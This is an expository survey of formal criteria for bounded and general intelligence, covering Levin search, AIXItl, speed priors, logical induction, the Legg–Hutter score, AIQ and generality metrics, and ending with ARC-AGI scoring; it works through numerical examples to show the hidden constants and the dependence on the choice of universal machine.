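Bounded optimality also does not make an agent general. If the class of environments contains only chess, the best program may be unable to do anything else, and for a single known environment it may be a memorised list of actions. An agent has a reason to learn only if the class leaves some uncertainty about the environment. The probabilities $p(E)$ then act as its inductive bias, which is at least explicit because the designer had to write them down.

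### A machine k times faster

A slightly faster processor can change which program is exactly optimal. Russell and Subramanian therefore borrowed complexity theory's practice of ignoring constant factors. A sorting method that always takes twice as long as another counts as equally good, but one whose time grows with the square of the list's length counts as worse than one whose time grows more slowly.

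Let $V^*(l,M,n)$ be the lowest value that program $l$ achieves on machine $M$ in any environment of complexity $n$. The program is asymptotically bounded optimal if there are constants $k$ and $n_0$ such that, for every rival $l'$ and every $n>n_0$,

$$V^*(l,kM,n)\ge V^*(l',M,n),$$

where $kM$ is the same machine running $k$ times faster.

This definition again gives a guarantee only in the limit. The program may fail in every environment of complexity up to $n_0$, and those may be the only environments it ever encounters. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with such a program "unless $k$ were enormous", but the definition allows the constant $k$ to be any size. If a program meets the definition, so does a copy that wastes 999 of every 1,000 steps. A second version, which uses average values, drops $n_0$ but keeps $k$.

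The constant is sometimes small and known. One example is a program that needs no information about when the deadline will come. It runs the best program for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on. If the deadline comes at time $t$, the next power of two is at most $2t$, and running every program up to and including the one for that power of two takes at most $4t$. So a machine four times as fast is always enough to match a program chosen with the deadline known in advance.

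With the three rules, this program earns 0.55 on the faster machine, while the bounded-optimal program earns 0.25 on the original one. But on the original machine, this program runs the first rule twice, never finishes the third, and earns only 0.16. The theorem is correct, but a designer who used it to choose a program for the original machine would have picked the worse one.

### Levin search

Other theories keep universality and add a time limit. The oldest is a search method that Levin published in 1973 for problems whose solutions are easy to check. Factoring a large number is one example, since multiplying the factors checks the answer. Levin search starts with a small time budget and gives every program of $\ell$ bits a fraction $2^{-\ell}$ of it. It runs each program for its share, checks the outputs, and doubles the budget if none of them is a solution.

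Suppose that a program of $\ell$ bits solves the problem in time $t$, including the check. The search succeeds once the budget exceeds $2^{\ell}t$. Because the budget doubles each round, the final budget can be up to twice this amount. All the earlier rounds together take no longer than the last one, so the total time is at most about $4\cdot2^{\ell}t$. For a 20-bit program that takes one second, the bound is about seven weeks. For a 100-bit program that takes only a microsecond, it is over $10^{17}$ years.

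Theorists call Levin search optimal because it is slower than the best program by at most a factor of $2^{\ell}$, which doesn't depend on the size of the problem, and big-O notation omits constant factors. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, remarks that such results may be "academic exercises" showing how irrelevant the notation can be in practice. Hutter devised a search method that reduces the factor to just above one, but it must first search for proofs about programs, which adds a constant that may also be huge.

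Schmidhuber's criterion replaces program length with a probability $P(p)$ that the designer assigns to each candidate $p$. A searcher is bias-optimal if, for every total time $T$, it finds any solution $p$ that takes at most $P(p)\,T$ to create and test. For example, if a solution has a probability of 1/1,000 and takes one second to create and test, the searcher must find it within 1,000 seconds. This guarantee holds for any finite search and has no hidden constant, but its usefulness depends on how much probability $P$ assigns to good solutions.

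In Schmidhuber's experiments, the searcher could reuse its earlier solutions, which raised the probability of programs that build on them. On a personal computer, it took about 0.3 days to learn to write $k$ ones followed by $k$ twos. Within a few more days, it found a program for the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which involves moving a stack of discs between pegs. The program solved every instance up to 30 discs, the largest of which takes more than a billion moves. Schmidhuber attributes part of this success to what the searcher reused from the first task.

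### AIXItl

Hutter's first idea for applying time limits to AIXI was to restrict the mixture to environments that a program of at most $l$ bits can simulate in at most $t$ steps, but he considered the resulting theorem useless in practice. In chess, it implies that the agent, given $2^l$ times the computation, is better than any brute-force minimax player with time $t$, but brute-force players with a reasonable time limit play very badly.

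AIXItl, the version he settled on, chooses among policies instead:

1. It goes through all strings of $l_P$ bits and keeps those that prove, for some program, that the program never overestimates its expected reward.
2. From these programs it discards any that are longer than $l$ bits. If one of the rest takes more than $t$ steps in a cycle, its estimate for that cycle counts as zero.
3. In each cycle it runs all the remaining programs, and each outputs an action and an estimate of the reward to come.
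4. It takes the action that comes with the highest estimate.

Without the proofs, a program could win every time by printing an absurdly high number. Hutter proves that AIXItl's estimate is always at least as high as that of any program that meets these conditions. Each cycle takes on the order of $2^l\cdot t$ steps, and Hutter calls the factor of $2^l$ unreasonably large. For $l=100$, it is again about $1.3\times10^{30}$. He notes that the setup takes far longer. It needs on the order of $l_P^2\cdot2^{l_P}$ steps, which is about $10^{307}$ for proofs of 1,000 bits.

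The theorem compares an agent that uses $2^l\cdot t$ steps per cycle with competing programs that use $t$. Suppose a designer can run $10^{18}$ steps per decision and any competing program of interest needs $10^9$. Then $l$ can be at most about 30, even ignoring the setup computation, so the guarantee covers only programs of up to about 30 bits, which is less than four characters of text. It does not cover a longer program that uses the same $10^{18}$ steps on one good strategy.

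Hutter lists other gaps. Some programs may act well but take unreasonably long to justify a high estimate. Others may be unable to continue what another program began, as a chess player may struggle to take over someone else's game. Like AIXI, AIXItl also depends on the choice of universal prior.

Potapov, Rodionov and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive Bias for Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, imagine two AIXItl agents playing repeated rock-paper-scissors. They expect the one with more computing power to win, presumably because it can work out what the other will do. A trivial program that chooses at random would at least draw on average. They also argue that eliminating every slowdown would not be enough, because an agent with no built-in knowledge of our world would still need far too many real actions to learn how to improve itself, and might have to repeat the whole of evolution. A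 standard that counts only computing steps does not include those actions.

### Speed priors and the Gödel machine

A speed prior penalises a hypothesis for its running time as well as its length. Schmidhuber defines one using a random procedure that chooses each program bit by a coin toss and requires a further toss to come up heads for each doubling of the time the program may run. The prior probability $S(x)$ is the chance that the output begins with $x$. Very slow programs contribute very little to $S(x)$, so a computer can calculate it to within any chosen error, which is impossible for Solomonoff's $M$.

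A somewhat weaker regret bound still holds. It follows from the definition that if a program of $\ell$ bits takes $t$ steps to print the data, the predictor's total log loss is at most about $2\ell+\log_2 t$ bits. The program length is doubled because reading each bit also halves the time allowance. For a program of 1,000 bits that takes a trillion steps, the bound is about 2,040 bits, compared with 1,000 for the Solomonoff predictor.

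Computing the forecasts is a much worse problem. The data may now have a probability of only $2^{-2040}$, and calculating a forecast directly means following all sequences of tosses until probabilities of that size no longer matter, which takes around $2^{2040}$ steps. The predictor that combines the hypotheses can therefore be slow even when the running time of each hypothesis is limited.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine addresses the hidden constants by rewriting its own program. It starts with any ordinary strategy and searches for proofs while running it. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial software, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and the reward to maximise over the remaining lifetime. If the machine finds a proof that switching to a particular new program is worth more than searching further, it switches.

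Every rewrite is an improvement according to the machine's axioms, and the definition accounts for a finite lifetime and the resources that computing actually uses. But no theorem guarantees that the search will find a rewrite before the lifetime ends. Until it finds one, the machine acts like its initial program with less time to compute. Potapov and colleagues expect proofs that a rewrite is an improvement to exist in very few cases, because an agent's decisions rest on induction from experience.

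### Logical induction

Limited computation also creates uncertainty about mathematics. Every digit of π is fixed, but a machine without time to compute a distant digit needs a probability for it. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a standard for such probabilities in *Logical Induction* (2016). Each day, a logical inductor sets prices between 0 and 1 for mathematical sentences, and these prices serve as its probabilities. A share in a sentence is worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. The inductor meets the standard if no polynomial-time program that trades at these prices can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

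They prove that a program can meet this criterion by constructing one. It simulates more and more traders, caps what each can lose, and looks for prices at which their combined trades make almost no profit, whichever sentences turn out to be true. The criterion implies many attractive properties, including that the prices converge and, in the limit, obey the laws of probability. If no efficient trader can find a pattern in some sequence of remote digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 0.1 along the sequence.

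Although the inductor is computable, the criterion is asymptotic. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if someone changes its prices on any finite number of days. All its prices for the first billion days could therefore be absurd. A trader might make a large profit from them, but the criterion rules out only unlimited profit. As with universal predictors, meeting the criterion implies nothing about performance over a finite lifetime. The logical induction algorithm is also far too slow for practical use.

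### Results for sources that run fast

Some recent work gives explicit bounds for a finite number of observations and still covers every source that a fast program could simulate. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that sees $T$ inputs, one after another, and predicts a yes-or-no label for each. A fixed rule from a known class determines the labels, but the inputs may depend on one another in any way. The bounds depend on the class's VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "yes above some threshold" have a VC dimension of only 1, but even they are unlearnable if an adversary picks the inputs, because the adversary can keep picking inputs on which the remaining candidate rules disagree.

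Now let the learner draw $N$ complete sequences of inputs from a simulator. If the simulator matches the source exactly, the expected number of mistakes is at most a constant times

$$d\log T+\frac{dT}{N}.$$

With $d=10$, a million inputs and a million samples, this is about 210, ignoring the constant. If the expected log loss of the simulator's distribution exceeds the true source's by $D$ bits, the bound gains the terms $dD$ and $DT/\log(1+N/T)$.

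The learner doesn't need to know the source, because Voitovych and colleagues construct a single simulator that covers every source a program can sample within a given polynomial time. For this simulator, $D$ is roughly the length of the shortest fast program for the source. They compare the result with Levin search, which also hides a factor exponential in program length. If $D$ is 100 bits, the last term alone exceeds $T$ unless the learner draws about $2^{100}$ samples per input. They also prove that this trade-off between samples and accuracy is essentially unavoidable.

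The bound improves greatly if the simulator can continue any given history, instead of only producing whole sequences from the start. The learner then makes at most a constant times $\sqrt{dT(1+D)}$ more mistakes than the best rule in the class. For $D=100$, $d=10$ and a million inputs, the square root is about 32,000, or 3 per cent of the inputs. But if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), as most cryptographers believe, no efficient program can continue histories in this way for the universal simulator. Voitovych and colleagues construct an efficient simulator of this kind for narrower families, such as systems whose next state is a linear function of the current one plus noise.

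Goldberg and colleagues explain that, under standard cryptographic conjectures, no efficient learner can handle all efficiently samplable sources, though more restricted tasks may well have efficient algorithms. They conclude that ordinary Kolmogorov complexity is an inadequate foundation for efficient learning, which also requires a theory of short programs that run fast and of how hard they are to find.

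A cipher shows the difference. Suppose a fast program expands a secret 256-bit key into a million bits that look random. The Solomonoff predictor's total loss is at most the combined length of the key and the program, perhaps a few thousand bits. If the cipher is secure, any efficient predictor loses about a million bits. The hypothesis "this cipher with this key" is short and quick to run, so a prior that penalises slow programs still gives it substantial weight. The difficulty is finding the key among $2^{256}$ possibilities.

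### Stated classes and hidden constants

The table lists what each approach fixes in advance, what it lets grow without limit, and what it guarantees while that quantity is still finite. Here $\ell$ is the length of the best program and $t$ is its running time, except for AIXItl, where $t$ is the time limit per cycle.

| Standard or method | Held fixed | Goes to infinity | Promised at a finite time |
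|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded optimality | Machine, environments and their probabilities | Nothing | The highest expected value of any program on that machine |
| Asymptotic bounded optimality (worst case) | Machine and class of environments | Complexity of the environment | Above complexity $n_0$, a match for any rival, given a machine $k$ times faster |
| Levin search | Programming language and a test for solutions | Problem size, in the claim of optimality | A solution within about $4\cdot2^{\ell}t$ |
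| AIXItl | Universal prior and the limits $l$, $t$ and $l_P$ | Nothing | Estimates as high as any qualifying rival's, for $2^l$ times the computation |
| Speed prior | Universal machine | Nothing | A loss of about $2\ell+\log_2 t$ bits on deterministic data, with exponential computation |
| Gödel machine | Axioms, initial program and lifetime | Nothing | Only provable improvements, and perhaps none |
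| Logical induction | Class of traders and a source of theorems | Number of days | Nothing |
| Universal simulator | Class of rules and time limit on the source | Number of inputs, in the claim that mistakes become rare | A bound on mistakes, with no force until $N/T$ is about $2^{D}$ |

Most of these guarantees hold at a finite time, so not all of them assume unlimited data or computation. But the bounds for the universal methods exceed any real agent's resources, and two designs that both satisfy them can differ enormously. The guarantees that a designer could use apply to narrow cases, such as a set of 40 networks, a good prior over candidate programs, or linear systems with noise.

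The exponential factors come from the number of candidate programs. There are $2^{100}$ programs of 100 bits, and a search that favors none of them will on average try a large share before it finds the right one. A designer who knows enough to give the right program a probability of 1/1,000 shortens the search by a factor of about $10^{27}$. A universal method can use such knowledge, called an inductive bias, only if someone supplies it or the method has learned it from earlier problems.

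Making a specialised program universal takes almost no extra computing time. Suppose any specialised program for problems with checkable solutions is modified to give a millionth of its computing time to Levin search. The combined program is about a millionth slower than the original, and it has a universal guarantee with a constant a million times larger than that of Levin search alone. On any problem that needs a new program of 100 bits, it will still behave like the original for as long as it is in use. A standard based on the guarantee, without regard to the constant, would rank the combined program above the original.

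## The Legg–Hutter score as a test of generality

A specialised program that gives a millionth of its time to Levin search gains a universal guarantee, but few people would call it general. A criterion of generality should be able to explain why. It should meet at least four requirements:

1. It separates a general agent from a very good specialist.
2. It applies to agents with finite speed, memory and lifetime.
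3. Its verdicts don't depend on arbitrary choices.
4. Someone can measure it, at least in part.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, takes another list of requirements from Carnap: a definition should be close to ordinary usage, exact, fruitful for science and simple. Carnap allowed some distance from ordinary usage if science gained by it, as when zoologists stopped counting whales as fish. A criterion that ranked a pure specialist as more general than a generalist would need a similar scientific gain to justify departing from ordinary usage.

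### The formula

The best-known candidate comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They surveyed the definitions that psychologists and AI researchers had given and condensed them into one, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal version is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi.$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, and $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simple environments more weight, as in the universal prior. The goals are part of the environments, because each environment defines what is rewarded.

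The limit on total reward replaces a discount rate. Legg and Hutter did not want to fix how far ahead an agent should look, because some tasks would always require it to look further (five moves are enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess). Each environment therefore sets its own schedule of rewards. In one of their examples, the agent earns $2^{-k}$ in cycle $k$ whenever its action differs from its previous one, so the first ten cycles offer over 99 per cent of the total possible reward. An agent that runs for only a thousand cycles still has a meaningful score, and one that learns quickly scores higher than one that learns the same thing slowly.

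AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, because the score is the average reward that AIXI maximises. Legg and Hutter derived the score from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to match AIXI's equations. AIXI's top score is therefore not independent evidence for either the agent or the score.

The score applies to agents with finite resources, but it ignores how much time and memory they use. The environment waits for each move, so Russell and Subramanian's chess program that takes $10^{50}$ times too long would get full marks. Leike and Hutter point out that a computable agent can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's first $k$ actions in a table. If future rewards count 10 per cent less with each step, 44 steps are enough to come within 0.01. With two possible percepts per step, the table has about 18 trillion entries, and nobody knows how to compute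 them. Legg and Hutter accept this consequence, saying that they do not care whether an agent is efficient or uses a gigantic table, so long as it performs well. They reject resource limits as part of the definition.

### A specialist that outscores a generalist

Legg and Hutter argue that their score ranks specialists low. They compare Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, with a very simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. Deep Blue gets little reward outside chess, and chess is a fairly complex environment. If the shortest program for chess has 1,000 bits, perfect play adds at most $2^{-1000}$ to the score, or about $10^{-301}$. The simple learner adds far more, about $10^{-8}$, by getting an extra 0.01 of reward in a single environment of 20 bits.

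But the score can also favour the specialist. Suppose that there are only three environments, A, B and C, with complexities of 2, 3 and 4 bits. Their weights are then 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. The specialist earns the full reward of 1 in A and nothing elsewhere, so it scores 0.25. The generalist earns 0.5 in all three, so it scores

$$0.5\times\left(\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\tfrac1{16}\right)\approx0.22.$$

If we choose a different universal machine, on which C has 2 bits and A has 4, the specialist's score falls to 0.06. The generalist earns the same reward in every environment, so its score is still 0.22, and it now ranks first.

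Part of the trouble is that the score is an average, so it ignores how rewards are spread over the environments. If one environment has weight $w$, an agent that is perfect there and useless everywhere else outscores any agent that earns less than $w$ in every environment. Equal weights would reduce this problem, but they are impossible with infinitely many environments.

A defender could answer that on a sensible machine the heavily weighted environments are trivial and any competent learner masters them, so only a very odd specialist could gain an advantage from them. This is a fair answer for Deep Blue, but it depends on the choice of machine. A machine with the rules of chess built in would give Deep Blue a high score. Less contrived machines also weight environments differently. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that a machine resembling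 the programming language Lisp would give more weight to environments built from lists, while one resembling Prolog would favour environments with logical rules.

### How far a change of machine can move the ranking

By the invariance theorem, changing the machine alters each complexity by at most a constant $c$, and so each score by at most a factor of $2^c$. In the example, $c$ is 2, and the specialist's score fell by the full factor of four. In prediction, a constant loss hardly matters over a long sequence, but the factor here doesn't shrink, because the score is a single number.

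The theorem therefore guarantees that one agent stays above another only if its score is more than $2^{2c}$ times as high. Scores are never that far apart in practice. Some environment gives the full reward whatever the agent does, and if its program has $h$ bits, every agent scores at least $2^{-h}$. No agent scores more than 1, so the largest possible ratio between two scores is $2^h$. For the theorem to guarantee any ranking, the interpreter between the two machines would have to be less than half as long as the program for an environment that only gives out reward.

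Leike and Hutter show how bad the reversals can be. For AIXI with any universal prior, they construct an environment that pays 0 forever if the agent starts with AIXI's first action and 1 forever if it starts with any other. Mixing this environment into the prior with a weight of 0.999 leaves the prior universal. Under the score based on the new prior, AIXI with the original prior gets at most 0.001, while an agent that starts with any other action and then does nothing useful gets at least 0.999. The change makes the weight of every other environment about 1,000 times smaller, which is equivalent to adding only about ten bits to its description.

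Dogmatic priors have similar effects. A score based on one can give an agent that does nothing almost the highest possible value, and an AIXI that plans with one can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible value of an ordinary score. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is subjective. Hibbard (2011), in *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, had already shown that the measure is unbiased only if one constrains the choice of universal machine, and proved a no-free-lunch theorem for a version with finite-state machines. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes a different objection to the weights. It supports judging an agent by its decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor that leads to the factor $2^{-K}$.

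### What defenders reply

Legg and Hutter conceded from the start that changing the machine can change the ranking. They suggested allowing only simple machines, and expected the choice among these to make little difference to highly intelligent agents. Legg and Veness also allow the agent to practise on sample environments before the test. Practice would solve the problem of the ruinous first action for an ordinary AIXI, which would soon learn that this action almost always ends badly. Practice might not help an AIXI with a dogmatic prior, which might never try anything else.

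*From AGI to ASI* offers a different defence. It uses the score to describe a continuum of intelligence, on which human-level AI and superintelligence are far apart, and argues that a continuum needs no exact thresholds. It adds that the score is not meant literally. This answers the question of how high a score must be to count as general, but it does not resolve the three-environment example, which concerns the order of the agents. A continuum still needs an order, so two versions of the score should agree about which of two agents is more intelligent.

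The same report considers the complaint that "all computable tasks" is too broad a class. One could keep only the tasks that people care about now or will care about in future, but this would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. A milder option is to keep every task and give more weight to the interesting ones. Dominance still holds, because every environment has a positive weight, but the score is no longer neutral, because someone has to decide which tasks are interesting. The report accepts that the choice of universal machine may matter in practice, and suggests that training on as much data as possible from sources of interest may be the remedy.

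Legg and Veness suggest that reweighting could lead to a machine that resembles the real world so closely that each challenge is weighted by its real probability. The score would then be almost the same as Russell and Subramanian's average over a stated class of environments, except that it would still ignore thinking time. It would be more useful to a designer than the original score, and its assumptions would be open to inspection. But it would measure competence in the world the designer expects, which is generality only if that world is varied.

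### Estimating the score with random programs

Nobody can compute $\Upsilon$, because nobody can compute $K$. Legg and Veness built a test that estimates something close to it, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient or AIQ. They wrote the environments in BF, a language with only eight instructions, to which they added one that produces a random symbol. The test has four steps:

1. Write a program by choosing symbols at random until the symbol for "end" comes up. Short programs come up more often, so the test needs no further weights.
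2. Discard the program if it lacks an instruction to read or to write, or if it runs for more than 1,000 steps in any cycle.
3. Let the agent interact with the program for a fixed number of cycles, with rewards between −100 and 100. Then do so again with the sign of every reward reversed.
4. Average the results over many programs.

Reversing the rewards also gives an AIQ of zero to any agent that ignores them. Such an agent behaves the same way in both runs, so it can expect to lose in one whatever it earns in the other. Deep Blue would score zero even in a test full of chess, because half the games would reward losing. AIQ therefore separates learners from fixed specialists, whatever language the test uses. But because AIQ is an average, like the original score, it can still rank a narrow learner above a broad one.

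Legg and Veness tested six agents, most of them on 10,000 programs. When each trial lasted 100,000 cycles, the agents finished in the expected order. From last to first, they were an agent that acted at random, one that only tracked the average reward of each action, three versions of Q-learning (a standard method that learns a value for each action in each situation), and MC-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI. In shorter trials MC-AIXI no longer came first, though the others kept their order. It seemed to learn slowly but to end up with the most powerful model of the world. Which agent has the highest AIQ therefore depends on the trial length, which the tester has to choose.

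The ranking hardly changed when Legg and Veness altered details of the machine, such as the number of symbols, the order in which the agent receives its reward and observation, or the limit on computing time. This is evidence that small changes to the machine have little effect on how ordinary agents rank, and it makes Leike and Hutter's examples seem less of a problem in practice. The tests don't show whether the ranking would hold in a language unlike BF. Legg and Veness acknowledge that they have a single data point, but take some hope from its being the first machine they tried.

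The test is also a poor measure of any particular difficult skill. With eight or more equally likely symbols, a given program of 20 symbols turns up less than once in $10^{18}$ draws. Long programs as a group are common enough, but Legg and Veness could make no sense of many of those with about 30 symbols, and they found those with fewer than five dull. A high AIQ means that an agent learns quickly in many small and mostly strange worlds. The experiment did not test whether such an agent would also learn medicine or plumbing quickly.

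### Tests that people can take

The first usable test of this kind was the C-test, which the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and a colleague published in 1998. Test-takers supply the next or missing letter in a sequence. For example, "a, d, g, j" continues with "m" and has a complexity of 9, while "c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d" continues with "d" and has a complexity of 14. The test measures complexity with a computable variant of $K$ that also counts running time. Each question has one explanation much simpler than any other. Legg and Hutter note that this makes the test less sensitive to the choice of machine, since a small change in program lengths will not change the right answer.

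This robustness requires a lot of computation. According to Legg and Veness, finding the complexity of a program of 15 symbols meant running more than two trillion programs. The questions are also passive, so the person or machine taking the test never has to explore, although AIXI's own guarantees fail when exploration is needed.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, in *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010), therefore proposed an interactive test for any subject, whether human, animal or machine. The anYnt project's *Anytime Universal Intelligence* describes the central idea as a test that the tester can stop at any time. It should converge quickly on the subject's level of intelligence and give a better estimate the longer it runs. That suits a bounded agent, because the tester never has to wait for a limit.

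In 2011, Javier Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and others tested the approach by giving people and a Q-learning program the same tasks, set in worlds with three, six or nine states and random connections between them. The people did no better than the program. Legg and Veness suspect that random patterns suit algorithms better than people. It is much more likely that such small worlds are too narrow a sample of what people can learn than that people are less general than they believe, though Legg and Hutter had already wondered whether a human would score very highly.

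### Generality as a separate quantity

All these tests give a single number, which rises if an agent gets better at the tasks it already does well. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) replace that number with two measures. They argue that an agent with limited resources can't solve everything, so the most one can ask of a general agent is that it solves all tasks up to some level of difficulty. They call that level the agent's capability, and they use generality to mean how closely the agent fits the pattern of solving every task up to that level and none beyond it.

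Let $\psi(h)$ be the share of tasks of difficulty $h$ that the agent solves. Capability $\Psi$ is the area under this curve, and the spread $S$ measures how far the curve is from a single sharp step:

$$\Psi=\int_0^\infty\psi(h)\,dh,\qquad S=\sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh-\Psi^2}.$$

Generality is $1/S$. Suppose that difficulties run evenly from 0 to 10. Three agents that each solve half of all the tasks have the same capability, but very different generality:

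| Tasks that the agent solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task up to difficulty 5, none beyond | 5 | 0 | infinite |
| Half of the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Every task above difficulty 5, none below | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

A chess program is at least as narrow as the second agent. At any level of difficulty, it solves the chess problems and fails at the rest. We can therefore use the measure to identify it as a specialist without first dividing the tasks into subjects. If a fully general agent, like the first, solves one task, we can also infer that it will solve every easier one.

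A task's difficulty is different from its complexity in the Legg–Hutter formula. Legg and Hutter describe an enormously complex environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does. This task is as easy as a task can be, but its complexity would give it a tiny weight in their score.

The measure has worked on real data. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues reused the C-test results of 48 people and added those of 12 programs. Two simple programs that only look for arithmetic progressions scored high on capability but lower on generality than most of the people, because they solved some hard sequences and failed on easy ones of another type. In a separate test, 496 people each tried 23 maze puzzles, and capability had almost no correlation with (normalised) generality. Capability and generality evidently provide different information, and a tester can obtain both from a few dozen tasks.

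Neither number is enough by itself. An agent that solves nothing has a spread of zero, so its generality is infinite, and an agent that can do only trivial things may also be perfectly general. Partial success causes a subtler problem, because the curve $\psi$ records average performance at each difficulty, so half the reward on every task looks the same as the full reward on half of them. If the three environments in the earlier example are equally difficult, the generalist's average is 1/2 and the specialist's is 1/3, but these averages don't show which agent spread its success more evenly. The tester can turn rewards into passes and failures, but the comparison then depends on the pass mark they choose. At 0.4, the generalist passes in all three environments and the specialist in one, while at 0.6 the generalist passes in none and the specialist still passes in one.

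The most important choice is the difficulty function. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that sort 150 iris flowers into three species by the size of their petals and sepals. They first rated a flower as difficult if many of the ten flowers most similar to it belonged to other species. By this measure, the most general program was a type of decision tree. When they instead measured difficulty by the number of questions a decision tree needs to classify the flower, the most general program was a support vector machine (a method that draws boundaries between classes). The change also altered which program was most capable, and the correlation between capability and generality went from −0.32 to 0.11.

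So the arbitrary choice is now the difficulty function instead of the universal machine. Experiments can test a difficulty function, unlike the weights in the Legg–Hutter score, because agents should mostly fail on the tasks it rates as hard. The C-test's complexity measure predicted people's failures fairly well, although it came from the theory of computation, not psychology. But a tester who picks the difficulty function that best fits human results will tend to find that humans are general. An agent that finds different things easy will then look narrow, even if it can do a great deal.

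## Criteria of generality that count resources, learning or a finite range of goals

Measuring the difficulty of tasks is one way to tell a generalist from a specialist. Some researchers instead look at how much computation an agent uses, how quickly it learns, or which goals it can reach. Most of them aim to define general intelligence as a whole, so their definitions often mix how capable an agent is with how broad its abilities are.

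Two imaginary programs make the definitions easier to compare. One, the specialist, plays chess perfectly and can do nothing else. The other, the learner, can pick up any of ten board games, including chess, in an afternoon, but never plays any of them well. Suppose the learner earns 40 per cent of the available reward in each game, while the specialist earns all of it in chess and none in the other games. A criterion of generality should rank the learner above the specialist. It should also apply to agents with finite resources, avoid arbitrary choices and give a result that can be measured.

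### Reward per unit of computation

Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, starts from the Legg–Hutter score but lets the designer choose the weights, treats goals separately from environments, and charges the agent for its computation. The result is "efficient pragmatic general intelligence":

$$\Pi_{\text{Eff}}(\pi)=\sum_{\mu,g,T,Q}\frac{\nu(\mu)\,\gamma(g,\mu)\,\tau_{g,\mu}(|T|)\,\eta_{\mu,g,T}(Q)}{Q}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu,g,T}.$$

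Here $\nu(\mu)$ is the weight of environment $\mu$, and $\gamma(g,\mu)$ is the weight of goal $g$ in that environment. The factor $\tau$ is 1 if the period $T$ is a sensible length of time for the goal and 0 otherwise. $V$ is the expected reward, and $\eta(Q)$ is the probability that the agent uses $Q$ units of resources to obtain the reward.

If each of the ten games has a weight of 0.1, then without the division by $Q$ the learner scores 0.4 and the specialist 0.1, which is the right order. But if the specialist uses one unit of computation per game and the learner uses ten, the division lowers the learner's score to 0.04, while the specialist's stays at 0.1. A program that plays random legal moves can score higher than both. If it earns 1 per cent of the reward in every game and uses a thousandth of a unit per game, its score is 10.

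The motive for the division is sound. Potapov and colleagues also complain, about universal agents, that brute force is not smart in any intuitive sense even when it solves the problem. But a ratio rewards an agent for doing almost nothing while using very few resources. Goertzel mentions the alternative of treating performance and resource use as separate objectives and looking for agents that no other agent beats on both. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, which ranks AI models on a set of puzzles, does something similar by plotting each model's score against its cost per task. One could also fix the machine in advance, as bounded optimality does. On a machine that allows ten units per game, the learner scores 0.4, the specialist 0.1 and the random player 0.01.

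Goertzel treats breadth as largely independent of how well an agent performs, and measures it as the entropy of each context's share of the agent's total achievement. The specialist's entropy is zero because all its achievement comes from chess. The learner's is $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits. An agent that earned 1 per cent in every game would also have 3.32 bits, so breadth has to be considered together with performance.

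Entropy also depends on how finely we divide the contexts. If we count chess as ten contexts, one for each of ten equally common openings, the specialist's breadth rises to 3.32 bits and the learner's only to 3.65, although neither program has changed. The generality measure of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues avoids this problem because it sorts tasks by difficulty instead of subject.

### Adaptation under scarcity

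The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as the capacity of a system to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has fixed hardware, must respond in real time, and may face tasks its designer did not foresee.

Under Wang's definition, the learner qualifies but the specialist does not, because experience never changes how the specialist plays. AIXI meets only half of the definition, because it lacks knowledge of its environment but has unlimited computing time. So for Wang, the agent with the highest possible Legg–Hutter score is not at the top of the scale of intelligence, and a theorem about unlimited computation is not about intelligence as he defines it.

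The main objection is that the definition provides no numerical measure. A program that learns ten games in an afternoon and one that learns a single game in ten years both adapt under scarcity, and so, in a small way, does a spam filter that updates its word counts. A defender can answer that researchers can use a definition to decide what to study and leave the measuring to others. The definition also doesn't refer to people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) cites Wang for the point that a human-centred definition leaves out the enormous space of non-human intelligence.

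### Skill gained from experience

François Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence proposes measuring "skill-acquisition efficiency" relative to the learner's prior knowledge, its experience and how much the new tasks differ from those it has already met. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) summarises this as the ability to acquire new competencies from minimal experience. The specialist gets no credit for its chess, because it had all of that skill from the start, while the learner gets credit for each game it learns, and more if it needed less practice.

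Chollet also devised the ARC-AGI benchmarks to test the idea. The first two versions consist of visual puzzles in which the test-taker works out a rule from a few solved examples. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, puts an agent into small turn-based games without instructions, so it has to discover both the rules and the aim. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the baseline for each game is the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. To score an agent on a level, the baseline player's number of actions is divided by the agent's, and the result is squared and capped at 1, so an agent that needs ten times as many actions scores 1 per cent.

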